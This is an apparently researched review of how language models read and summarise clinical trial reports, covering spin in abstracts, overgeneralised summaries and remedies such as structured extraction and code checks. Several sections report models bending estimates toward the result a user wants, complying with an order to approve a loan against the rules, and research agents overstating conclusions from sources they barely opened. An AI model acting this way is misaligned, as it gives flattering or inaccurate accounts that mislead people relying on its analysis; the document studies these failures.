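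A model might also reasonably take "ladder" for a code name, because researchers often mask treatment names, as in the experiment with clinicians. Mo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the internal activity of one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, whether a word stood for an object or a treatment. When the model read about a "toaster" trial, the classifier identified "toaster" as a treatment after about six mentions. Random medical text containing the word did not have this effect. Mo and colleagues conclude that the evidence had overridden the model's prior knowledge of toasters. But the model may simply have inferred what the word referred to in that document, as a human reader would.

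MedCounterFact also cannot show whether the models relied on the trials' numbers or their conclusions, because the two still agree after the treatment's name is replaced.

### The user's wishes

Pressure can also come from the person asking. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models a dataset and the tools to analyse it. The data covered prices in six departments of 50 hospitals over 60 months, and 18 of the hospitals had merged with others. The researchers had generated the data themselves, so they knew the right answer. Mergers eventually raised prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and not at all in the other three departments. That is an average of 4.17%:

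$$\frac{8 + 10 + 7 + 0 + 0 + 0}{6} \approx 4.17$$

The increases were gradual, so a sound analysis that averages over the whole period after the mergers gives a smaller figure, about 1.8% or 2.2% depending on the method.

Allen and Peterson worded the request in three ways. In the neutral version, the user wanted "to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". In the second, the user wanted "to show" that hospitals raised prices, and in the third, that they did not. They ran each version 30 times per model (15 for Gemini models) and repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for 2,160 responses in total.

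The more accurate models generally gave higher estimates when the user wanted an increase and lower ones when the user did not. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reduced their estimates sharply under pressure to find no increase. Allen and Peterson publish the individual estimates only as charts, but they define the measure of this shift precisely:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{neutral estimate} - \text{estimate under pressure to find no increase}}{\text{neutral estimate}}$$

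The shift is calculated for each department and then averaged. If a model's estimate fell from 2% to 0.5% in every department, its shift would be 0.75. A model that ignored the user's wishes would have a shift of about 0.

By this measure, the models that were most accurate under the neutral request tended to shift the most, and newer models shifted more than older ones. Allen and Peterson conclude that accuracy and resistance to pressure may trade off against each other. The measure may exaggerate this trade-off, because a model too weak to detect any price increase would score 0, the same as a model that detected one and didn't shift under pressure. The researchers also graded each analysis from 0 to 9, and the best models lost the most points under pressure, but they also had the most points to lose. Even if the trade-off is exaggerated, the large shifts in the four frontier models are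 real.

The pressure also affected the choice of method. Models were generally most likely to use fixed effects, a standard way to allow for lasting differences between hospitals, when the request was neutral. Few models ever accounted for prices rising gradually, and those that did were mostly frontier models under pressure to find an increase. Accounting for the delay makes the estimated increase larger, so in these cases the user's wish pushed the models towards a better method.

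"I want to show" may be more than a wish. A model could take it as a request for the strongest case, like a lawyer's brief. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could present the findings sympathetically without changing the estimate. Their reply seems right for an estimate that falls to zero, but moving from 4.17% to 1.8% only means answering a slightly different question.

A model that reads a finished trial has less freedom in what it reports, because it cannot choose a different hazard ratio. This may be why wording a question positively or negatively had only a small effect when Yun, Kapoor and colleagues asked models about published abstracts.

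### Emotional stories and fixed rules

Models are hard to sway in some settings. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested eight models on decisions about loans, emergency care and student grade appeals. In one case, a bank requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse. The researchers built 162 prompts from nine basic cases by adding either a vivid story of hardship or a neutral passage of about the same length.

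The hardship stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −1.7 to 1.4. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 32B. Their decisions did depend on the facts they were given. When Chun and Elkins changed a decisive fact, for example by raising the credit score to 700, the models responded correctly 82.2% of the time. Most of the errors came from two of the grade appeals.

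The shift was still only 1.0 point when the researchers removed the original instruction to ignore personal stories. It was 2.4 points (−1.1 to 5.8) when they also removed the rules against using such stories and placed the story among the facts of the case. Unusual thresholds, such as a credit score of 723, made no difference either, so the models had not just memorised common cut-offs.

Chun and Elkins describe the effect as roughly 100 times smaller than in people, but that comparison relies on older studies of different decisions. No human participants judged the same nine cases.

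A one-line order to approve the application regardless of the rules raised the same models' approvals by 51 points, and seven of the eight models complied.

### Which differences could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in what determines the correct answer and in what the added text contributes:

| Test | What determines the answer | What the added text does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
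| Chun and Elkins, hardship story | A rule and a number in the prompt | Describes the applicant's distress | Approvals changed by −0.1 points |
| Chun and Elkins, direct order | The same rule and number | Tells the model to approve | Approvals rose by 51 points |
| Koechli and colleagues, full abstract | The result for the primary endpoint | Interprets the trial | o1 was right 97% of the time |
| Linzmayer and Elhadad, bare assertion | Medical knowledge outside the prompt | Names a wrong answer | GPT-5.4 chose it 43 points more often |
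| Allen and Peterson, user's wish | The model's own analysis of the data | Names the desired result | Frontier models' estimates moved towards it |

Models seem to do best when the prompt contains both a clear rule and the fact to apply it to. That would explain why they can reliably say whether a trial met its primary endpoint, yet gave treatments higher benefit scores after reading spin in the experiment with paired abstracts. There is no rule for converting a hazard ratio of 0.92 into a score out of 10. Reliance on clear rules also fits the abrupt changes at p = 0.05 that McShane and colleagues found, since applying thresholds strictly would help with credit scores but cause trouble with p-values.

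The content of the added text matters too. A model could easily ignore a story about hardship, which has no bearing on whether 672 is less than 680, and still follow a conclusion that calls a drug effective, because that conclusion directly addresses the question the model has to answer.

Authority probably matters too. Models gave little weight to patients' claims and a great deal to official statements and direct orders. Trial reports are formal and written by experts, so a model may treat their claims more like a guideline's than a patient's.

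No experiment has varied these features one at a time. The closest is a small test by Chun and Elkins, using cases with no clear answer. In one, the model had to judge whether a student had made "substantial progress", and the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points. The interval ran from −1.5 to 17.9, so this is only weak evidence that judgement calls are more vulnerable. A better test would be to give the same models spun and neutral versions of the same trial abstracts, and ask both whether the primary endpoint was met and how beneficial the treatment is.

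### Why wording can outweigh numbers

One explanation is that models cannot gauge how much a number should change their answers. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) tested this with real biological data and no persuasive prose. In a typical task, the model saw results from related experiments, with effect sizes and p-values, and then gave the probability that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell.

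The researchers scored these probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if the hypothesis held and 0 if it did not. Half of the hypotheses were true, so someone who always answered 50% would score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0)^2 = 0.25$$

and lower scores are better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better than 0.25. Yet they could tell stronger hypotheses from weaker ones. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 rated the true one higher about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. The models could rank the evidence but couldn't turn it into a sensible probability, and they also tended to overreact to individual results.

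A reader in that position might well rely on a sentence that states what the numbers mean, but this is conjecture, since Igoe and colleagues did not add any such sentences. Their task also requires knowledge of biology, so a model could score poorly without misreading the statistics. Training does seem to reduce the weakness. After the researchers trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to give accurate probabilities on these tasks, all three trained versions scored better than 0.25 in every field tested.

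Another explanation is that a model has to interpret a confidence interval but can adopt a conclusion such as "as effective as" directly. Linzmayer and Elhadad found some support for this in the DeepSeek model. They took 40 of its written chains of reasoning that had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the false statement, cut them off at various points and had the model finish them without that statement in the prompt. When the false statement was a clinical claim, about the first third of the chain was enough to produce the wrong answer at least half the time. When it was a bare assertion, nearly three-quarters of the chain was needed. This suggests that the clinical claim shaped the reasoning, while the assertion mainly affected the final choice. However, the researchers did not compare these chains with ordinary reasoning, in which a model may also settle on an answer late.

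Official-looking numbers can also sway a model. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports a test in which Claude and Qwen3 models judged answers about solar cell data. When they had no correct answer for comparison, the strongest judge accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from database queries, and two smaller ones accepted 53.9% and 72.3%. Models may therefore make these mistakes more because they readily accept whatever looks like a finished answer than because they prefer words to numbers.

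Explanations based on training are more speculative. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may reward answers that agree with them. Allen and Peterson suggest that this teaches models to detect what a user wants, and that more capable models are better at it. Chun and Elkins suggest that training also teaches models to put the rules of a task ahead of other text in the prompt. Both ideas are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. Allen and Peterson did not compare models trained with and without such ratings. Chun and Elkins did test a Qwen3 8B model that had not been trained to follow instructions, but it failed to produce a valid answer in 68.3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for models with that training. This suggests that a model needs the training to do the task at all, but it isn't evidence that the training protects the model from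 emotional stories. A further conjecture is that most papers in a model's training data have conclusions that agree with their results, so relying on the conclusion usually works and fails mainly when the authors have overstated their findings.

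## How slanted wording passes into summaries

People who use a model to read a trial report usually ask it for a summary, not a score out of 10. The summary may be misleading because the model repeats spin from the abstract or because it overstates the results of a sound report.

Human writers both repeat spin from their sources and add their own. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) compared 70 press releases about randomized trials with the trials' abstracts. The press release contained spin in 26 of the 28 cases (93%) where the abstract's conclusion did, and in 7 of the 42 cases (17%) where it didn't. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for language models, but separate experiments provide evidence on each problem.

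### Plain-language versions of spun abstracts

To test whether models repeat spin, Yun and colleagues gave their 22 models the 30 pairs of spun and neutral cancer abstracts and asked for explanations that a fifth grader (about age ten) could understand. They capped each summary at 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three of the 22 models, all good at detecting spin, then read the summaries and answered the same five questions as before.

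All three judges gave treatments higher benefit scores when the summary came from a spun abstract. The differences were close to those the same models had shown when they read the abstracts themselves:

| Judge | Spin effect, abstracts | Spin effect, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

The last column would be near zero if simplifying the text had removed the spin. On the second set of 150 abstracts, for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions, the differences between summaries were 0.80, 1.69 and 1.70.

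The size of the difference depended much more on which model scored the summaries than on which model wrote them. AlpaCare 7B showed the largest spin effect when it scored the abstracts (6.05), but the difference was not unusually large for the summaries it wrote. Choosing a summarizer that is less affected by spin may therefore not help much, because an accurate summary of a spun abstract will contain the spin.

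### What the summaries keep and drop

Yun and colleagues print six of the summaries, which show how this happens. In one trial, patients with brain tumours received either treatment A or observation alone. OpenBioLLM 70B summarised a spun and a neutral version of the trial's abstract. Both summaries say that the treatment did not help patients live or stay independent longer but did slow the cancer in the brain. The summary of the spun abstract ends with the lower risk of tumours returning. The summary of the neutral one mentions side effects, which the other leaves out, and ends by saying that the treatment was no better than observation for most outcomes.

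Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarized a neutral and a spun abstract of the same trial in children with leukaemia. It wrote that treatment A "wasn't better than the regular medicine" when given the neutral abstract. When given the spun one, it wrote that the medicine "didn't really change how long the kids lived", then that girls did better than boys, and then that using treatment A was "a good thing for survival". Readers can't resolve that contradiction because the summary gives no hazard ratio or p-value.

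None of the six summaries contains an effect size, a confidence interval or a p-value. The only outcome given in figures is a three-year survival rate of "25% to 32%", and the summary does not make clear which group had which rate. The models were told to write for a ten-year-old, who would have little use for a confidence interval. But readers of the Osborne abstract can check the phrase "as effective as" against an interval of 0.74 to 1.14, and people who read only a summary cannot. Even a fair phrase such as "no big difference" leaves out how precise the result was.

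Human writers drop the numbers too. In 41% of the press releases that Yavchitz and colleagues examined, the primary outcome appeared in words only.

### Why this does not show that spin grows

Yun and colleagues say that it remains unclear whether models amplify spin. The nearly equal columns in the table suggest that the gap between spun and neutral versions did not widen, but the experiment could miss another kind of exaggeration. Suppose a judge gives the spun and neutral abstracts scores of $b_s$ and $b_n$, and that summarizing them raises those scores by $a_s$ and $a_n$. The difference between the summaries is then

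$$(b_s + a_s) - (b_n + a_n) = (b_s - b_n) + (a_s - a_n)$$

A model that made every treatment sound one point better would have $a_s = a_n = 1$. The two would cancel out, leaving the spin effect unchanged even though every summary was too favourable. Researchers can detect this only by comparing each summary with its own source.

Using models as judges creates another problem, because the judges are also susceptible to spin. For the same summaries, the difference ranged from 2.47 to 4.32 depending on the judge. No patient or parent read the summaries, and the closest human evidence comes from the experiments in which patients and caregivers read news stories. Those experiments may not measure the effect of spin alone, because Boutron and colleagues also added cautions to the neutral stories, such as a reminder that few drugs in early trials win approval.

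A model that judges summaries in place of lay readers, such as patients, might also overestimate how far a broad claim would persuade them. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople, 240 people with advanced degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Some were generics, statements about a whole category with no word like "some" or "most", such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople rated the generics as more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still.

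### Overstatement that was not in the source

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from 10 models with their sources. They looked for three changes that broaden a claim: replacing a statement about particular patients with a generic one, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. They called a conclusion "generalized" if it had any of these features.

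Of the 100 medical abstracts they used, 20 already had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had one, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
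| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made summaries less accurate in five of the six models tested with and without the request. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, much as people find it hard not to think of something when told not to.

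In one of the clearer examples, a trial's authors concluded that two specific weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. It omitted the doses, the placebo comparison, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added the word "safe".

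Other cases are much milder. One abstract reported that aspirin resulted in more blood clots than enoxaparin after joint surgery, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective". Peters and Chin-Yee count this as an overgeneralization, though many doctors would think it a fair reading. They did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, so the 89 in the table is not a count of misleading summaries. Invented advice, probably the most harmful of the three changes, was rare. With the simple request, GPT-4 Turbo added recommendations to 5 of 200 summaries and dropped them from 7.

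The researchers recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That is reasonable for Claude 2, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it relies on a p-value just above the 0.05 threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a p-value of 0.064 and produced 40 generalized conclusions, while ChatGPT-4.5, which the researchers class among the models that overgeneralize, had a p-value of 0.047 and produced 41.

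Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with experts who summarize articles for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds exaggerate differences between common events. If 30% of the experts' summaries had generalized conclusions, the same odds ratio would put the models at

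$$\frac{4.85 \times 0.3/0.7}{1 + 4.85 \times 0.3/0.7} \approx 68\%$$

which is a little over twice as many. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, so it says nothing about how Claude compares with human experts.

### Summaries written from registry records

A published abstract always contains some interpretation by its authors. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, avoided most of it by using the ClinicalTrials.gov records of 200 completed trials, which give the outcomes and results but no authors' conclusion. Williams prompted GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to each summarize every trial, using only its record, separately for healthcare providers, for patients, and for insurers and other payers. This produced 1,800 summaries.

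One annotator then scored 51 summaries on six points, using 3 for fully faithful, 2 for a minor problem and 1 for a clear violation. Unsupported claims had the worst average, at 1.55. Factual accuracy, which covers whether the numbers are right, averaged 2.29. Selective reporting averaged 2.71, and statistical integrity, which covers claims about significance and confidence intervals, averaged 2.73.

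The mean score for unsupported claims was 1.55, so the 51 scores add up to 79, which is 28 above the minimum of 51. Those 28 extra points could come from 28 summaries that scored 2, 14 that scored 3, or a mixture. Between 23 and 37 of the summaries therefore had the lowest possible score. By the same reasoning, only 7 to 14 had any fault in statistical integrity.

The models therefore seem to have described the statistics fairly well but added claims the record did not contain. These claims need not favour the treatment, since even a true sentence about how a drug works would count as unsupported if the record did not mention it. Williams also concludes that the models tended to present results favourably, but an average of 2.71 for selective reporting means that most summaries had full marks. Only one annotator scored the summaries, so it is unclear how far another reader would have agreed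 with any of these scores.

Williams used a small model to estimate how well the record supported each sentence, but it did not catch the main fault, unsupported claims. Its scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's scores for those claims (−0.06). Giving the summarizing models ten related abstracts as background raised the average support score by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, that tiny change had a p-value below 0.0001, but it does not show that the models made fewer unsupported claims.

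### Writing the conclusion from the results

Removing the authors' conclusion is another way to keep it from influencing a model. For *MedConclusion*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million structured abstracts, cut out the conclusions and asked models to write new ones for a sample of 30,000. GPT-5.4 did best, scoring 73 out of 100 for similarity of meaning to the original conclusion and 85 for not contradicting it.

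These scores measure agreement with the authors' conclusions, so a spun conclusion counts as the right answer. A model that read Osborne's results and wrote that the trial had not shown a difference would lose marks for not matching "at least as effective as". Some spin remains even when the conclusion is removed, since Osborne's results section also contains the phrase "as effective as". Li and colleagues present the dataset partly as a source of training examples, and a model trained to reproduce these conclusions could learn to overstate results as well as to reason about them.

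The request also affected which numbers the models included. When the prompt asked for a summary instead of a conclusion, agreement with the numbers in the original conclusion fell by 22 points for GPT-5.4 and 28 for Gemini 3 Flash. The summaries may have included figures that the authors left out of their conclusions, which would give readers more to check, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the numbers were wrong. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4's score for not contradicting the authors was 85 when GPT-5.4 Mini judged it and 98 when Gemini 3 Flash did.

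### Newer systems

The most recent evidence comes from AI agents that search for sources and write long reports. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems on four sets of research questions and used a model to judge whether each conclusion was materially stronger than the cited documents supported. The share of conclusions judged too strong ranged from 23% for GPT-5.6 Luna on one set to 93% for Gemini Deep Research on another, and was about half for Claude Opus 5.5. A human annotator agreed with 62% of the judge's verdicts that a conclusion was too strong, so the true rates may be lower.

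The agents overstated conclusions partly because they had hardly read their sources. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave them the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions reduced it much less.

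## Ways to make the reading depend on the numbers

Singha Roy and colleagues tried giving the model full documents with stricter instructions, but this still relies on the model to weigh the words against the figures. Other remedies leave less to the model by hiding some of the text, having the model copy figures into a form before it judges anything, or using ordinary code for the arithmetic. A remedy is easier to check when it leaves less to the model, but even code needs the right numbers as input.

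### Telling the model about spin

Yun and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. Two tell the model whether the abstract contains spin and add that a spun abstract deserves more scepticism. This label is correct in one prompt, while in the other it is the model's own answer from the detection test, right or wrong. The third prompt gives no label and asks the model to decide whether the abstract contains spin and then, in the same reply, to score the treatment in light of that decision.

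| Prompt | Spin effect, 30 cancer pairs | Spin effect, 150 pairs from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| With the model's own label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| With the correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Judge spin, then score | 1.14 | a smaller reduction than with correct labels |

Correct labels helped on both sets, but someone has to find the spin first. The models' own labels did not help on the second set, where average detection accuracy was only 60%. A wrong label can do harm by marking a spun abstract as sound.

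Having the models judge spin first worked best on the cancer abstracts. The effect of spin fell from 2.50 to 0.87 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 3.13 to 0.90 for GPT-4o. For six of the seven proprietary models, the effect ended between 0.10 and 1.33, inside the clinicians' interval. Med42 70B improved much less, from 4.83 to 3.60.

A smaller spin effect does not prove that a model is reading the trial more accurately. Claude 3.5 Haiku was barely better than chance at detecting spin (57%), yet its spin effect fell from 2.97 to 0.73 when it had to judge spin first. Across all 22 models, that prompt reduced the effect more than giving them the correct spin labels did. Recognising spin therefore can't fully explain the reduction, and the prompt may just make models more cautious about everything.

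GPT-4o Mini's scores for the cervical screening trial fit that explanation. With the third prompt, its score for the spun version fell from 7 to 4, but its score for the neutral version also fell, from 3 to 2, although that version had no spin to correct for. (With its own labels the scores were 7 and 2, so the gap widened.)

All 30 cancer trials in this experiment missed their primary endpoints, so it can't show whether a model has become too pessimistic about all drugs, including those that work. A correction can also overshoot. AlpaCare 7B's gap went from 6.05 to −1.29, meaning it now rated treatments lower after reading the spun version than after the unspun one. Negative values like this pull the average down, and ignoring the signs, the average gap with the third prompt was 1.27 rather than 1.14.

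Prompts are easy to add and probably worth using, but they need testing on each model because a sensible-looking warning can backfire, as the statisticians' principles on p-values did.

### Hiding the conclusion

A model that never sees the authors' conclusion has to form its own from the methods and results. The conclusion is easy to remove from a structured abstract, but no published experiment seems to have measured whether removing it reduces the spin effect. Koechli and colleagues withheld the results from models, but never the conclusion. Li and colleagues withheld the conclusion, but graded the models on whether they agreed with it.

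Hiding one section may not hide the authors' view. Windisch and colleagues gave three models only the titles of 250 cancer trials, and the models correctly judged whether the trial had succeeded in 79% to 88% of cases. Few titles stated the result outright, since the researchers had to edit only 13 when they reversed the outcomes. The models must have used subtler hints or remembered the trials. The results section can also contain interpretation, as Osborne's does, and hiding the conclusion doesn't reveal results that the authors chose to leave out.

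Removing the conclusion also removes honest warnings. When a trial fails, many researchers say plainly in the conclusion that the treatment did not work, and a model that is weak at statistics may need that statement to read the result correctly.

Koechli and colleagues suggest instead having a model classify each trial twice, once from the conclusion alone and once from the full abstract. An editor then looks at any trial whose classification changes from success to failure. With o1, this flagged 10 of the 104 failed trials, 2 of them only because o1 had confused the old and new treatments. If about half of the 104 abstracts contained spin, as audits suggest, the method missed most of it. It would not flag a conclusion that admits the failure and then praises the drug anyway, because both readings would classify the trial as a failure.

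### Filling in fields before judging

A stricter approach splits the reading into two steps. In the first, the model receives the report and fills in a form:

- the primary endpoint, and whether the event is good or bad for patients
- the estimate, its scale and which treatment comes first in the comparison
- the confidence interval and its level, and the p-value
- the non-inferiority margin, if there is one, and where the report states it

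The second step receives only the form, so its input doesn't include the phrase "at least as effective as". The form must allow "not reported" as an answer, or the model may make up a margin.

Several systems already divide the work in this way. *Eligibility-Aware Evidence Synthesis* (2026) describes a system for combining clinical trials in which the model only turns text into fields and code does all the comparisons. If a field has the wrong type or format, the system falls back on fixed rules instead of prompting the model again. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) adds a second model that looks for each extracted number in the paper's results, tables or figure captions. The second model's instructions are to exclude numbers that describe other studies and to treat 3.77 and 3.78 as different values.

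This second check would catch an invented number, but not necessarily a real number in the wrong field. For example, the true-positive rate of 14.4% in the spun cervical screening abstract appears in the results, but it belongs to a subgroup. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) identifies linking a value to what it describes as one of the steps where extraction fails.

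Better instructions help somewhat. In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o Mini retrieved up to 15% more of the relevant data from trial reports when given prompts written for the particular extraction task. The gains were mainly in statistical results. All three models are now well behind the best. People also make mistakes when extracting data. *EviSearch* (2026) cites an audit of meta-analyses that could not reproduce the extracted data for 17% of trials.

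Putting results in clean fields does not guarantee that a model will judge them soundly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave poorly calibrated probabilities even though Igoe and colleagues showed them no persuasive prose. The order of the evidence also affected models' answers. Instructing models to start from a 50% chance that the hypothesis was true improved calibration modestly but made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones. So when a fixed rule can settle the question, as with a non-inferiority margin, it is better to apply the rule than to ask a model to judge.

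### Comparing the endpoint with the registry

The form can accurately record an endpoint that the investigators chose after seeing the data. To catch this, a reader has to compare the reported endpoint with the one in the trial registry. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, cites a summary of 27 studies in which the median mismatch rate was 31%. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found at least one inconsistency in 33.4% of trials, and the trials with a changed primary outcome reported larger effects.

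Ajdovec and colleagues tested the core of this task, deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome. Because most of their pairs did not match, they relied mainly on the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of claimed matches that were real) with recall (the share of real matches that the models found). For their best combination of small models, it was

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.758 \times 0.793}{0.758 + 0.793} \approx 0.78$$

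The models missed about 110 of the 534 real matches and wrongly matched about 135 of the 1,962 pairs that differed. In a check for outcome switching, a missed match would lead to a false accusation against honest investigators, and a wrong match would leave a real switch undetected.

Earlier researchers reached F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.90 with BERT, an older type of language model, after training it on labelled outcome pairs. Their test data still contained duplicates, which probably made the task easier. The small models did poorly on abbreviations and long sentences, and they accepted outcomes that were only partly reported. An instruction to reject partial matches helped some of them but made Llama 3 8B reject so many pairs that it found only 33% of real matches.

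Larger models with a more careful procedure did much better. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini to compare the original registrations of 150 trials with the versions that included results. The models split each outcome into parts, such as the measurement used and any cut-off, then paired the outcomes across the two versions and compared them part by part. They paired 99.0% of matching outcomes correctly, spotted 195 of the 203 outcomes missing from the later version and caught every change between primary and secondary status. The comparison cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial.

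The approach found 97% of the changes in how an outcome was defined, and 95% of the changes it reported were real. Those figures make the approach look slightly better than it is, because 689 of the 821 paired outcomes had changed in some way. They imply that it wrongly reported a change in roughly a quarter of the 132 that had not. Many of the real changes only added missing detail, which isn't outcome switching. Both documents came from the registry, where outcomes have their own fields, and outcomes are harder to find in a journal article.

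*RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares registrations with articles. The user chooses what to compare, a search step finds the relevant passages in both documents, and a model then judges each item separately and quotes its evidence. In the paper's invented example, the registered outcome is the change in a blood sugar measure, but the article reports the proportion of patients whose level fell below 7.0%. The tool flags this as a deviation. When it cannot find a registered secondary outcome in the article, it returns "insufficient evidence" rather than treating the outcome as dropped by the investigators. Its accuracy is still being evaluated.

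### Letting code do the arithmetic

Once the figures are in fields, a short program can check them and apply the decision rule. Suppose a model extracts the following from an invented trial in which the event is death: a hazard ratio of 0.88 (new drug over old), a 95% interval of 0.75 to 1.03, P = .03 and a margin of 1.10. The authors write that the drug "significantly reduced deaths". The program takes four steps:

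1. Check that the estimate lies midway between the limits on the logarithmic scale. Here $\sqrt{0.75 \times 1.03} \approx 0.88$, so it does.
2. Recompute the p-value from the interval:

$$SE = \frac{\ln 1.03 - \ln 0.75}{3.92} \approx 0.081 \qquad z = \frac{\ln 0.88}{0.081} \approx -1.58 \qquad p \approx 0.11$$

3. Compare the interval with the margin and with 1. The upper limit is below 1.10, so the drug is non-inferior. The interval includes 1, so the trial has not shown that the drug is better.
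4. Compare these results with what the authors wrote, and send any conflict to a person.

Allowing for rounding, the recomputed p-value is between about 0.09 and 0.15, not the reported 0.03. Either the reported p-value or another figure is wrong, and the interval does not support the claim that the drug significantly reduced deaths.

The same steps catch some errors and miss others:

| Error | What the program finds | Caught? |
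|---|---|---|
| The report gives P = .03 | The interval implies about 0.11 | Yes |
| The authors claim superiority | The interval includes 1 | Yes |
| The model copies the upper limit as 1.30 | The midpoint is 0.99, not 0.88 | Yes |
| The model copies a subgroup result, 0.70 (0.52 to 0.94), P = .02 | The figures agree, so the verdict is "superior" | No |
| The model records the event as recovery, not death | The figures agree, but the verdict has the wrong direction | No |
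| The authors omit a registered endpoint that failed | Nothing to check | No |
| The investigators chose the margin after seeing the results | The margin looks like any other | No |

The program checks only whether the figures are consistent with each other, so it can accept the wrong figures. The subgroup error is probably the most dangerous, because the verdict looks as if it has passed a test. Checking against the registry could catch the omitted endpoint and sometimes the late margin.

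A mismatch is a reason to check the report, but it can be a false alarm. Investigators sometimes take the p-value from one statistical test and the interval from another, or they report a 90% interval and the model records it as 95%.

Checks like this are older than language models. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes statcheck, a program that recomputes p-values from the test statistics printed in psychology papers. Researchers ran it on about 250,000 p-values and found at least one mismatch in around half of the papers.

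Models can help write the decision rules if people test the rules before use. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped turn clinical guidelines into code. The researchers tested the code on examples, reviewed it by hand and froze it before the evaluation. After that, a model only extracted facts from patient records, and the same facts always led to the same decision.

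Code will apply a cutoff of p = 0.05 at least as rigidly as the models that McShane and colleagues tested, so it should report the interval along with any conclusion. A better rule is to compare the interval with the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Tanboga uses such a rule to sort trials into six categories, and a result with p above 0.05 can be inconclusive, negative or neutral.

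If the raw data are available, code can check more than consistency. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, had AI agents that write research papers attach a few lines of code to every number, showing how to calculate it from the data. In a random sample of 300 numbers, people who repeated the calculations by hand found 16 errors, and rerunning the agents' code caught 14 of them. In both misses, the code calculated a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence, so having the raw data did not solve the subgroup problem. One, for example, counted 14 data series, although two were variants of others.

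Whether the check was optional also mattered. Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to revise the papers. It left an average of 3.08 errors per paper without the check, 2.96 when the check was optional, and none when the check ran automatically after every edit. Claude Opus 5.5 removed all the errors even when the check was optional, though this result covers only 8 papers.

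Asking a model to review the finished paper was no substitute. As with spin, the models could point to the problem, but it had little effect on their scores. When papers contained five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten reviews by Claude models quoted at least one, but the review scores fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

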